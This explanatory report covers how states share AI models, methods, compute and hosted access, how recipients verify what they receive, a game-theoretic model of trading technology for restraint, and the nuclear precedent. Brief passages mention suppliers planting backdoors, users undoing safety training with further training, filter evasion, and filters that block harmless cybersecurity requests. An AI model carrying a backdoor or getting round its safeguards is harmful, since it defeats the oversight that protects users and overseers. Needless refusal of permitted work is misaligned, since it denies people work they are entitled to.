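# Sharing AI models, methods, computing power and access between states, and verifying what is shared

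## What states can share in AI and what a recipient needs to check

International AI sharing is any arrangement under which a state, company or consortium gives others the use of artificial intelligence they did not build. The supplier can hand over a finished model, explain the methods it used to build one, provide the computing power that models need, or keep a model on its own machines and let foreigners use it over a network. These options leave the supplier with different amounts of control.

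For now most countries can only be recipients. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China have about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, and all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. A country that relies on either has to ask whether the supply will last, because access can be cut off, as it was in June 2026 when an American export order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models for users everywhere. It also has to ask whether it is getting what the supplier promised.

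Authenticity means that the shared material is what the supplier says it is and that nobody has altered it. Completeness means that the supplier has shared everything the agreement covers. A delivery can be authentic but incomplete if, for example, the supplier sends a genuine model but withholds a stronger one that it had also agreed to share.

### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI model is a network of small processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training consists of feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes, so whatever the model learns ends up in the weights. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run or change the model.

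Developers build an AI system in stages. They first collect and clean the training data, which for a general-purpose model means an immense number of examples from across the internet. Pre-training on this data takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, which needs less computing power and much more human labour, developers reward good answers, penalise bad ones and teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They then add an interface and content filters and put the system into service. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

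Every use of the model after training is inference, in which the model takes in a request and computes an answer. Inference needs the same kind of hardware as training, though far less of it for any one user. Newer models need more because they reason at length before they answer. "Compute" refers both to the chips and data centres and to the work they do.

Algorithmic knowledge is the code, designs, procedures and know-how that go into training. It is separate from the model, so a country can hold a model's weights without knowing how to train a successor. Some of this knowledge is in documents and some is only in the heads of experienced staff. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories as something "which money alone does not buy".

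With hosted access, the supplier keeps the weights and the recipient sends requests over a network. The *International AI Safety Report* ranks access arrangements from most closed to most open. The most closed models are available only to their developer. The next levels allow use through a single application, then through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests, then through an API that also lets customers adapt the model to their needs. Open-weight models follow, whose weights anyone can download, and the most open releases include the data and code as well. For an agreement between states, the most important step is from API access to downloadable weights, because nobody can recall weights after release.

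Hosted access lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation does not require access to the original model's weights. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

### What counts as sharing, and why states do it

The most careful sorting of the options comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that a state or company could share:

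- development resources, meaning compute, technical talent, data, and information about training algorithms and procedures;
- access to finished systems, whether through applications, APIs or downloadable weights;
- financial proceeds, such as a portion of AI companies' profits or of tax revenue.

This section covers development resources and access. Money is more flexible, since the recipient can spend it on AI or anything else, but it is left out because a bank transfer raises no technical questions about what was received. The Centre's "access" category is a little too broad for examining those questions. It groups downloadable weights with hosted services, although the recipient has most of the control over downloaded weights and the provider keeps most of the control over a hosted service.

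Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for sharing. One is economic growth and development in poorer countries, where the gains from AI might otherwise arrive late or hardly at all. Another is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share to win allies and markets, to ease competition in which rivals cut corners on safety, or to get something in return, such as a promise to restrain AI development.

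These motives lead governments to prefer different transfers. A government that wants other countries to depend on its technology will favour hosted access, whereas one that wants independence will ask for weights, methods and chips. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that dependence can look like an advantage to the supplier, although it looks like a harm to anyone who cares about self-determination.

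Researchers differ somewhat on how safety relates to sharing AI. Dennis and colleagues treat the spread of dangerous capabilities as a challenge for sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes safety in the concept itself, with non-proliferation as one of three pillars alongside the redistribution of gains and the transfer of technology. Under this definition, a transfer without safe conditions hardly counts as benefit sharing, so controls on the recipient are part of the agreement from the start.

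A state that wants AI for cyber defence has a reason to negotiate for the best closed models, even though formal sharing may otherwise be redundant because markets and open-weight releases spread AI anyway. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, but the gap is wider on some tasks that governments care about. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test included 41 tasks that required working attacks on a browser component. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of twenty tasks.

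### A model without the chips to run it

An AI resource may be of little use without others, a problem Dennis and colleagues call "resource interdependence". For example, any country can get Kimi K3's weights for free, but may be able to do little with the weights alone.

Getting the files is easy. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (also called weights), and Hyperstack, a cloud company, puts the download at about 1,561 gigabytes. The download takes about twenty minutes at ten gigabits a second, and the files fit on one ordinary hard drive.

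Running the model is harder, because the chips have to hold the weights in fast memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that inference needs about 20 per cent more memory than the model itself occupies. For Kimi K3 that comes to roughly 1,900 gigabytes, or two dozen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. *Kimi K3*, the deployment guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, calls for at least eight GB300 chips, which have much more memory, and for several machines to handle real traffic. Moonshot itself recommends sixty-four or more accelerators. Eight GB300 chips are enough to get answers from the model, but a government that wants to serve thousands of officials needs many more. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that possession of weights is "necessary but not sufficient".

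A moderately wealthy state can afford the hardware to run a model it receives. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 chip at about $25,000 in early 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running models on sensitive government work costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what it takes to compete in training. But many countries start with nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. A country in the Compute Desert can't run the weights it receives until it builds a data centre or rents space in someone else's.

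Other resources have the same weakness. Chips are of limited use to a country without engineers, and training engineers does not guarantee that they will stay. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India remained there in 2022. Details of a training method are of little use to a recipient without computing power and data. The largest known datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to about 128 million books.

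Some proposals try to address this by bundling resources. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led joint project that could send its model to one licensed organisation in each participating state. That organisation would serve local users, so each country would need only one well-equipped host. Bundling also matters for verification, because without it a supplier could technically comply with an agreement by sending weights it knew the recipient could not run.

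### The four transfers compared

| Transfer | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the recipient copy it? | What "authentic" would mean | What "complete" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, although it can stop sending updates | Yes, at almost no cost | The files are the model that the supplier named and tested, with no hidden changes | Every model and version the agreement covers, with the supporting files to run them |
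| Algorithmic knowledge | No | Yes, through documents and through staff who move | The methods are the ones the supplier really uses, and they work as described | Every step needed to repeat the training, including unwritten know-how |
| Compute | Yes for rented capacity; hardly for chips already delivered | No | The chips are of the stated type and run the recipient's work without tampering | The full agreed capacity, at the agreed times |
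| Hosted access | Yes, at once | Not directly, though distillation can imitate it in part | The model that answers is the one the supplier named, and not a cheaper substitute | All the promised abilities, with nothing switched off for foreign users |

For software, the answers in the middle columns are linked. A supplier can take back only what the recipient cannot simply copy, so once a recipient is safe from a cut-off, the supplier can no longer restrain it. The trade-off is less stark for compute. Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud capacity as needed, which makes it attractive to a cautious supplier. Delivered chips stay with the recipient, but nobody can duplicate them, and they lose value quickly as faster ones come out.

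Completeness is the vaguest entry in the table, and two recent releases show how widely its meaning can vary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models whose developers published the final weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), the logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the code for each step. The final weights take up a little over 0.9 terabytes, a small part of the release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, but NVIDIA lists the size of the model's training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed.

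The Kimi K3 release is enough for a ministry that wants to run the model, but too little for a country that hopes to train the next one. If an agreement promises "the model" without saying whether the recipient should be able to run it or train its successor, the recipient has nothing definite to check.

### The supplier, the recipient and the thief

A supplier may send less than it promised because, as Dennis and colleagues note, states may hesitate to share resources if they expect to lose their lead. It might deliver a weaker version, leave a step out of the training procedure, or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It might also keep to the agreement for some years and then stop, which could leave a recipient that had planned around the supply worse off than if it had never signed. The *International AI Safety Report* finds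 that outsiders know little about how companies build the most advanced models, and least about the ones that companies use internally. Recipients may therefore not know enough to notice that something is missing. Checking a delivered file can establish a good deal about that file, but much less about what else the supplier has.

The recipient may misuse what it gets or pass it to a party outside the agreement (onward transfer). Weights are the most exposed to both risks. A user who holds them can undo a model's safety training with some further training. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a model on local hardware is difficult or impossible to monitor, while a host can watch the requests that come in. Onward transfer can also happen without a deliberate policy, since a single official could copy the weights to a hard drive.

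Finally, an outsider may steal the material from either side. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may still have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The same report says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. Sharing weights makes theft harder to prevent, because each country that holds a copy adds a site and staff to protect, and a thief can target the least secure.

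Protecting against one of these parties can increase exposure to another. A recipient that inspects the supplier's code and training data to check that nothing is missing will learn things the supplier never agreed to share. A supplier that monitors the recipient's chips for misuse may be able to read the recipient's secrets. An inspection team from either side adds more people with access whom an outsider could bribe.

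## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

A state that shares its technology risks theft, misuse and onward transfer, so it will usually want something in return, which may be that a rival stops racing it. In a technology-for-restraint bargain, the leader shares part of what it knows and the laggard gives up a line of research that could endanger everyone. The laggard gets useful technology without having to discover it independently. The leader no longer fears that the laggard will overtake it, so it has less reason to rush.

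Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, worked out when two rivals would keep such a bargain with no higher authority to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which supports civilian nuclear programmes and checks that they stay civilian. The paper is a draft marked "preliminary" that no journal seems to have published, and its page at the Centre for the Governance of AI has only the abstract. Some results come from proofs and others from computer searches over particular values, so the model is more useful for showing whether a factor makes the bargain easier or harder to keep than for forecasting what real states will do.

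### How the model works

The game has two states and no fixed end. Each state holds a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts one or more units ahead. Every period runs as follows.

1. Each state chooses whether to do research. Research costs 1, and every other payoff is measured against that cost.
2. A state that researches has a fixed chance of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure that hurts both states equally. Stafford and Trager's examples of harm that spreads include the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly destroyed over a trillion dollars.
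3. Each discovery at the frontier has some chance of being the breakthrough to "transformative AI". Nobody knows beforehand which discovery it will be. The first state to reach it wins, and the race is over.
4. If the race is still on, the state that is ahead decides how many units to give the other. These units carry no risk of failure for the recipient, because the leader has already learned what goes wrong with them.

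Each unit of knowledge yields a fixed benefit per period. The leader keeps the whole benefit if it alone holds the unit, and the two states split it equally if both do. By giving away a unit, the leader therefore gives up half of that unit's benefit in every later period. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a prize each period and the loser suffers a loss each period.

Without an agreement, the two states race. If ordinary AI knowledge is valuable enough, both keep researching until one wins, however far behind the other is. If it is less valuable, a state that falls too far behind drops out permanently.

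Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older unit, so the gap stays the same. It hands over nothing after the final discovery, because that breakthrough ends the game. If the leader fails to hand over a unit it owes, or the laggard does research, both return to racing permanently, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger. While the agreement holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard's stock grows without research of its own, and failures fall by half because only one state is experimenting.

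### A worked example

Stafford and Trager give one set of values for which the deal holds at exactly one distance between the rivals. The discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff next period counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff now, and 1 in every period for ever is worth 20. Research yields a discovery 40 per cent of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten is the breakthrough. Each state that researches causes failures that reduce both sides' payoffs by 0.25 per period on average. A unit of knowledge yields 0.9 per period, the winner's prize is 1 per period, and the loser loses 4.

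The leader is tempted to make a discovery and then withhold the older unit it owes. An unshared unit brings in 0.9 per period and a shared one 0.45, and the extra 0.45 per period forever is worth 9. The leader has to weigh that gain against a race with twice the failures and some chance of losing. Winning the race brings in 5 more per period than losing it, which is worth 100 from the moment the race ends. The laggard is tempted to race by the chance of winning, but it would have to fund its own research, suffer the resulting failures and lose the free technology.

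The figures below come from solving the model's equations with these values. The last two columns show each side's gain from keeping the deal instead of breaking it, in units of one period's research cost.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 35% | +3.3 | −4.1 |
| 2 units | 24% | +0.8 | +2.2 |
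| 3 units | 17% | −0.5 | +5.8 |

With a gap of one, the laggard defects because a better than one-in-three chance of winning is worth more to it than free technology. With a gap of two, both cooperate. With a gap of three or more, the leader defects because it is safe enough that the unit it would give away matters more to it than the protection it would get. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. At a gap of two, the leader prefers cooperation by less than the cost of one period's research, so a modest error about the rival's position could still prevent a deal.

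High stakes make this deal possible because they make the leader willing to share its technology. If the harm to the loser drops from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader refuses at every gap because it no longer fears defeat enough. Other work on races is less encouraging. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that excessive rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim discoveries. Those firms are promised no restraint in exchange for disclosure, which may explain much of the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage.

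The Goldilocks effect also depends on the value of ordinary AI and the harm that failures would do. When ordinary AI has little value, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without an agreement. If failures would do enough harm, the leader will share however far behind the laggard is, to prevent it from causing more of them. When ordinary AI is too valuable, both sides race whatever the gap between them.

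### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

Instead of sharing discoveries, the leader could pay the laggard not to race. Money is easier to count and gives away no secrets. But the leader keeps researching while the laggard does not, so each discovery the leader makes widens the gap. A more distant rival is less of a threat, so the most the leader would pay to keep it out of the race falls steadily. The laggard may eventually be so far behind that it would not race even without the money, and the leader then stops paying.

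If the leader pays the laggard not to race but shares no knowledge, the gap between them grows until the laggard no longer has a chance in the race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and would rather start racing just before that point. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard a reason to leave earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the two never sign the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard is as able to resume racing in the fiftieth period as in the first.

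Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge and paying cash both work for some parameter values, while only cash works for others. Only sharing knowledge works when ordinary discoveries come fast but the breakthrough is probably far off. If discoveries are rare, cash payments can last so long that the laggard is content to take them. Cash also has an advantage if an unforeseen quarrel breaks out, because a laggard that has fallen far behind is less likely to restart the race.

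Hosted access looks more like cash in this respect. Stafford and Trager mention it in a footnote as another way to compensate a laggard, which would use the technology without learning how it works, so its own knowledge would not grow. Model weights are an intermediate case, since the recipient does not learn from them how to train a successor. Of the four kinds of transfer, algorithmic knowledge best preserves the threat on which the bargain depends, but it also helps a cheating laggard most.

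### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

The basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Two extensions drop that assumption for one side at a time.

In the first, the laggard can research in secret. It cannot make much use of what it discovers without revealing the research, and a failure during testing also reveals it and ends the deal. But if the research goes badly, the laggard still receives the leader's technology. For some parameter values, the laggard benefits from cheating, so the leader expects it to cheat and never agrees to share. For others, the laggard gains nothing by cheating, even though the leader cannot check. This is more likely when the breakthrough is many periods away or when failures are frequent or damaging.

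In the second extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can no longer demand a unit for each new one. Stafford and Trager instead require the leader to share one unit every few periods regardless of its progress, which the laggard can check. This schedule makes the deal fragile, because a leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard, which cannot tell bad luck from cheating, then goes back to racing. The agreement still holds for a middle range of discovery rates and benefits, provided the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon.

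The timetable is useful to a recipient worried about completeness, because the recipient can check named items against named dates without knowing what else the supplier has. But a leader can keep to the timetable and still pull further ahead in secret. Stafford and Trager are not very worried about this, since the laggard has already conceded the breakthrough and the leader cannot profit commercially from discoveries it hides. Their argument is weaker for military or intelligence uses, where a state can benefit from a discovery without revealing it.

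In both extensions, only one side cannot observe the other, and the draft does not solve the case in which neither side can. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need at least some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

### Where the assumptions strain

In the model, knowledge comes in equal units that either state can count. In practice, one AI method may save a great deal of computing power while a dozen others save none, and a method's value depends on what the recipient already has. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either would work as a contract term, but the two states still wouldn't know how far apart they are, and in the worked example an error of one unit is enough to turn a stable deal into a race.

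The threat to stop sharing has less force if the laggard can turn to a second supplier, and one laggard's promise of restraint matters less if a third country keeps racing. *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* (2025) describes how rivalry between the United States and China can improve poorer countries' access to technology and their ability to bargain for it. It also predicts that a lasting reduction in tension would weaken both powers' incentive to trade technology for political support. A stable deal between them could therefore leave smaller recipients with worse offers.

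The most doubtful assumption is that the laggard accepts defeat. In the example, a defeated laggard loses 4 per period forever, and the deal does not reduce that loss. The laggard accepts the deal because racing would be worse. The game ends with the breakthrough, so the model does not cover what a defeated great power might do next, and the draft leaves conflict and sabotage to future work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model, which suggests that restraint depends heavily on the level of hostility. A laggard holds back from using a risky technology when the rivalry is moderate or when the laggard is not very capable, but this restraint is much less secure between bitter rivals of similar ability.

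A government that thought losing would leave it permanently subordinate would probably ask for more than a steady supply of older discoveries. It might want a say in decisions about the breakthrough itself, as in proposals for jointly owned projects, or want the leader to accept limits too.

### The nuclear precedent

States have traded technology for restraint before. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) sets out such an exchange between five nuclear-armed states and states without nuclear weapons. The latter agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Parties able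 to help must also cooperate in developing these uses elsewhere, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. Article VI requires every party to negotiate towards disarmament.

The promise to share technology came late in the negotiations. According to Stafford and Trager, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a ban on transferring weapons technology. Other states objected that this would permanently divide the world into states with nuclear weapons and states without them. American intelligence had judged several of the objectors capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began to revise the draft in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved a version with the guarantees on peaceful technology in June 1968. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, because some states were close enough to a bomb to make the offer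 of technology worthwhile, while most were far enough from one to accept it.

Dane Swango disputes that reading. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it had no commitment to help states that renounced nuclear weapons, and he points out that it also shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Security guarantees mattered too. The case shows that promises of technology helped persuade states to sign, but it cannot show that those promises would have been enough alone.

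Most of what recipients get today has little to do with weapons. According to the IAEA's annual report for 2024, 151 countries and territories received help through its technical cooperation programme, which had 810 active projects. That year the agency delivered equipment for cancer care and for diagnosing diseases that pass from animals to people, supported agriculture and food safety, and advised governments on small reactors. An equivalent body for AI might likewise share mainly narrow medical or agricultural systems and exclude the most general models.

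Researchers disagree about whether help with civilian nuclear programmes has spread the ability to build bombs. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fuhrmann gives the example of India, whose 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied.

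Nicholas Miller's *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Belfer Center, 2017) is more reassuring. More than fifteen countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor came online in the mid-1950s. Only five of them already had a nuclear energy programme when they began, and of those only Argentina had a working power reactor. Miller accepts that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that they also attract the attention of foreign intelligence services and leave the country dependent on imported fuel and parts, which suppliers can cut off.

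The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Fuhrmann counts every kind of civilian cooperation, including training, while Miller looks at energy programmes, where dependence on suppliers is greatest. Some of Fuhrmann's correlation may also reflect reverse causation, since a government already considering weapons has a reason to ask for civilian help. Together, the findings suggest that know-how is the riskiest thing to share, because the recipient keeps it after relations break down. They also suggest that the best source of leverage is a continuing supply of something the recipient cannot make. Article X of the NPT also lets any party withdraw on three months' notice, and a state that withdraws keeps its trained scientists.

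The bargain is now under strain. The treaty has 191 parties, but its five-yearly review conference failed in May 2026 to agree on a final document for the third time in a row (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on wording that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Many states without nuclear weapons were also unhappy that the nuclear powers would not commit to urgent arms control talks. The NPT calls for restraint by the nuclear powers, but after more than half a century the other states still resent how little they have seen. This is directly relevant to AI because Stafford and Trager's bargain does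 not call for any restraint by the leader.

### Offers of access, and the charge of coercion

Under some proposals, a state would give others monitored use of an AI model instead of sharing the knowledge behind it. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen proposes that the United States give allies monitored access to its private frontier models in exchange for action at home against the spread of weaponised AI. A competitor such as China might receive narrow defensive systems if it credibly promised to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights. The supplier could offer a model one to three generations old, restrict what it answers, or limit its speed.

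Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Unmonitored access to the best models and a veto over their deployment would both count as power-sharing. Justen admits that the distinction is blurry, but it helps explain why modest offers may fail. A state asked to abandon its own advanced AI programme is unlikely to settle for something its rival can switch off. States that expect a reward for slowing down may also speed up first to improve their bargaining position. Stafford and Trager's results suggest the same incentive, because the leader in their example makes concessions only to a laggard that is close enough to threaten it.

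Diplomacy in 2026 has so far dealt with smaller steps. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported in May that the US and China had agreed to establish shared guardrails, while their disputes over chip exports and access to computing power continued. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists China's access to American models among the questions a dialogue still has to settle. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the two countries exchange methods for testing models, such as how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. It advises against revealing specialised knowledge in fields like biology or the prompts each side uses to extract sensitive data. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* also proposes starting with an exchange of information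 about risks, without expecting an agreement at that stage. None of these steps would trade frontier access for a halt to research, but they might build some of the trust that such a trade would need.

Many potential recipients worry more about the long-term effects of accepting a generous offer. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) warn that "sharing" may in practice mean dependency, and that the United States could use it to reinforce its dominance. They cite earlier global health schemes in which poorer countries gave up genetic resources and usually did not receive the resulting products. They want recipients to negotiate from strength, and suggest that India could use the size of its market to demand both access to frontier AI and the means to build it at home.

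Whether an offer is coercive depends largely on how the recipient would fare if it later refused. A country that declines at the outset and is no worse off has turned down a trade. But once it accepts, closes its own laboratories and moves its hospitals and ministries onto a foreign model, refusing becomes harder, and the supplier can add demands that were not in the original agreement. The Anthropic shutdown of June 2026 showed how quickly access can end.

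Defenders of conditional supply can answer that leverage makes such agreements self-enforcing. Miller counts the threat of American sanctions on nuclear energy programmes among the important reasons why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan do not have nuclear weapons. Many people would call that a success, although the supplier was clearly using dependence to control what other governments do. The objection does not defeat every bargain, because it counts most against deals in which the recipient's own abilities wither and least against those that leave the recipient able to walk away. That ability to walk away is also what keeps Stafford and Trager's agreement stable.

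### Delivery in stages

If the supplier delivers in small parts, each after a period in which the recipient has kept its promise, a side that is cheated loses only the latest delivery or period of restraint. In the worked example, one shared unit is worth 9 to the laggard over time, and the leader loses the same amount by sharing it. A leader that shares one unit and then finds the laggard cheating has lost 9. Had it handed over ten units on signing, it would have lost 90 and would have no further deliveries to withhold. The laggard also risks little, since it gives up a 40 per cent chance of one discovery in a period without research.

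Justen recommends a similar approach for states that deeply mistrust each other, in which each side takes small, reversible steps before any large one. China, for example, could halt part of its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could still threaten to resume racing if the United States broke its word. Moving in small steps also suits the way know-how passes between organisations. Lee (2025), in *Relational Contracting and International Technology Transfer*, studied drug companies and the manufacturers they hire around the world, and found that technology transfers between them can develop into long-term relationships that allow intensive exchange of knowledge.

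Staged deliveries discourage cheating only while the recipient still expects something valuable. Suppose a treaty provides for ten deliveries. After the tenth, the recipient has nothing more to lose by cheating, so the supplier has reason to withhold it. The ninth then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier delivery. Stafford and Trager's agreement avoids this problem because nobody knows when it will end. In the example, each period has a 4 per cent chance of producing the breakthrough that ends the exchange. Negotiators could leave the number of deliveries open, or make the last ones small.

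A one-time handover of model weights is poorly suited to a staged exchange. The supplier cannot usefully send the weights in instalments, because half of them would not provide half of the model's capability. Nobody can recall the file after delivery, so the supplier takes on all of its risk in a single day, while the recipient's restraint has to last for years. A series of models comes closer to a staged exchange. The supplier could deliver each older generation after a period of compliance, and the prospect of the next would give the recipient a reason to keep complying. The strength of that incentive depends on how fast models go out of date. A recipient that is satisfied with what it has, or that can download a comparable open-weight model, would lose little by cheating.

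Escrow could cover part of the risk that remains when technology is delivered in stages. Each party deposits something valuable with a neutral third party and forfeits it, perhaps to the other side, if it breaks the agreement. Justen offers this as a speculative idea and has not examined the historical cases. Escrow would suit the end of a delivery schedule, when the deposit could give a party a reason to comply after there are no more instalments to withhold. The parties would still have to agree on who holds the deposit and who decides whether a breach has occurred, which is hard when the rivals are the two most powerful states. The deposit must also be worth more than the gain from cheating. Justen warns that a state close to a decisive technological advantage might be able to abandon nearly all its commitments with few consequences, and in that case no sum of money would be large enough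 to deter it.

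## Access to models that stay on the supplier's computers

Hosted access lets a country with no AI chips use the most capable models. But the supplier can cut off access at any time, and its government can order it to, as the United States did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### From request to logged answer

One of the two models Anthropic switched off was Claude Fable 5, which it sold to the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describe the safeguards. A request to a model of this kind goes through five steps.

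1. The customer opens an account, and the supplier decides how much proof of identity to ask for. The customer's software then attaches a secret key to each request, which shows the supplier whose request it is.
2. The supplier's servers check that the account is valid and within its usage limits.
3. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to detect harmful uses, examine the request.
4. The model computes an answer on the supplier's chips, and the classifiers examine that too. If they flag something, Fable 5 does not answer. The user gets a notice, and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
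5. The supplier returns the answer and stores a record of the exchange. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the filters.

The customer pays by the token. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives Fable's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a ministry that sends a 100,000-token report and receives a 2,000-token summary pays $1.10.

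This arrangement leaves the supplier with six controls, all of which Anthropic used in 2026.

| Control | What the supplier decides | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Who may have an account, and on what proof | It set security requirements for organisations that wanted its restricted model, but could not reliably check the nationality of ordinary users |
| Usage limits | How much each customer may use | When Fable 5 came back in July, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week, and after that needed credits |
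| Filters | Which requests the model answers | It blocked many harmless cybersecurity requests to be sure of stopping harmful ones |
| Monitoring | What to record, and for how long | It made 30-day data retention a condition of using Fable 5 |
| Model changes | Which version and safeguards the customer gets | It added a stricter classifier in June |
| Withdrawal | Whether the service continues | It switched off two models for everyone on June 12 |

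Recipients notice filters more than any other control in daily use. Classifiers cannot always tell an attack from defensive work, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, with a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A foreign agency looking for flaws in its own software will therefore have some requests blocked, even if it follows the rules. When an older model answers instead, a notice tells the agency. If a supplier substituted a weaker model without saying so, the recipient would have to run tests to find out.

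Monitoring helps the supplier spot misuse, including attempts to copy the model through distillation. The supplier could also learn from the monitoring logs what a foreign ministry is working on.

### Public, vetted and evaluator access

Ordinary commercial access is open to almost anyone who pays and accepts the terms. Vetted access is for organisations that the supplier has checked, and usually comes with fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic offered a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but with some of Fable 5's filters removed. Anyone who gets past Fable 5's filters may therefore reach some of the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos users. This helps explain why a government might treat a flaw in the filters as a security matter.

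Government evaluators want to know what a model can do without its filters and how those filters fail, which is hard to learn with an ordinary customer's access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes. Britain's AI Security Institute helped attack them before launch. Anthropic has since promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, staff to work with the evaluators, and computing power for tests. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

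An evaluator can check a supplier's claims better than any customer can. But permission to study a model doesn't include permission to run a health service on it, so a government that wants to do both has to negotiate for each.

### Project Glasswing abroad

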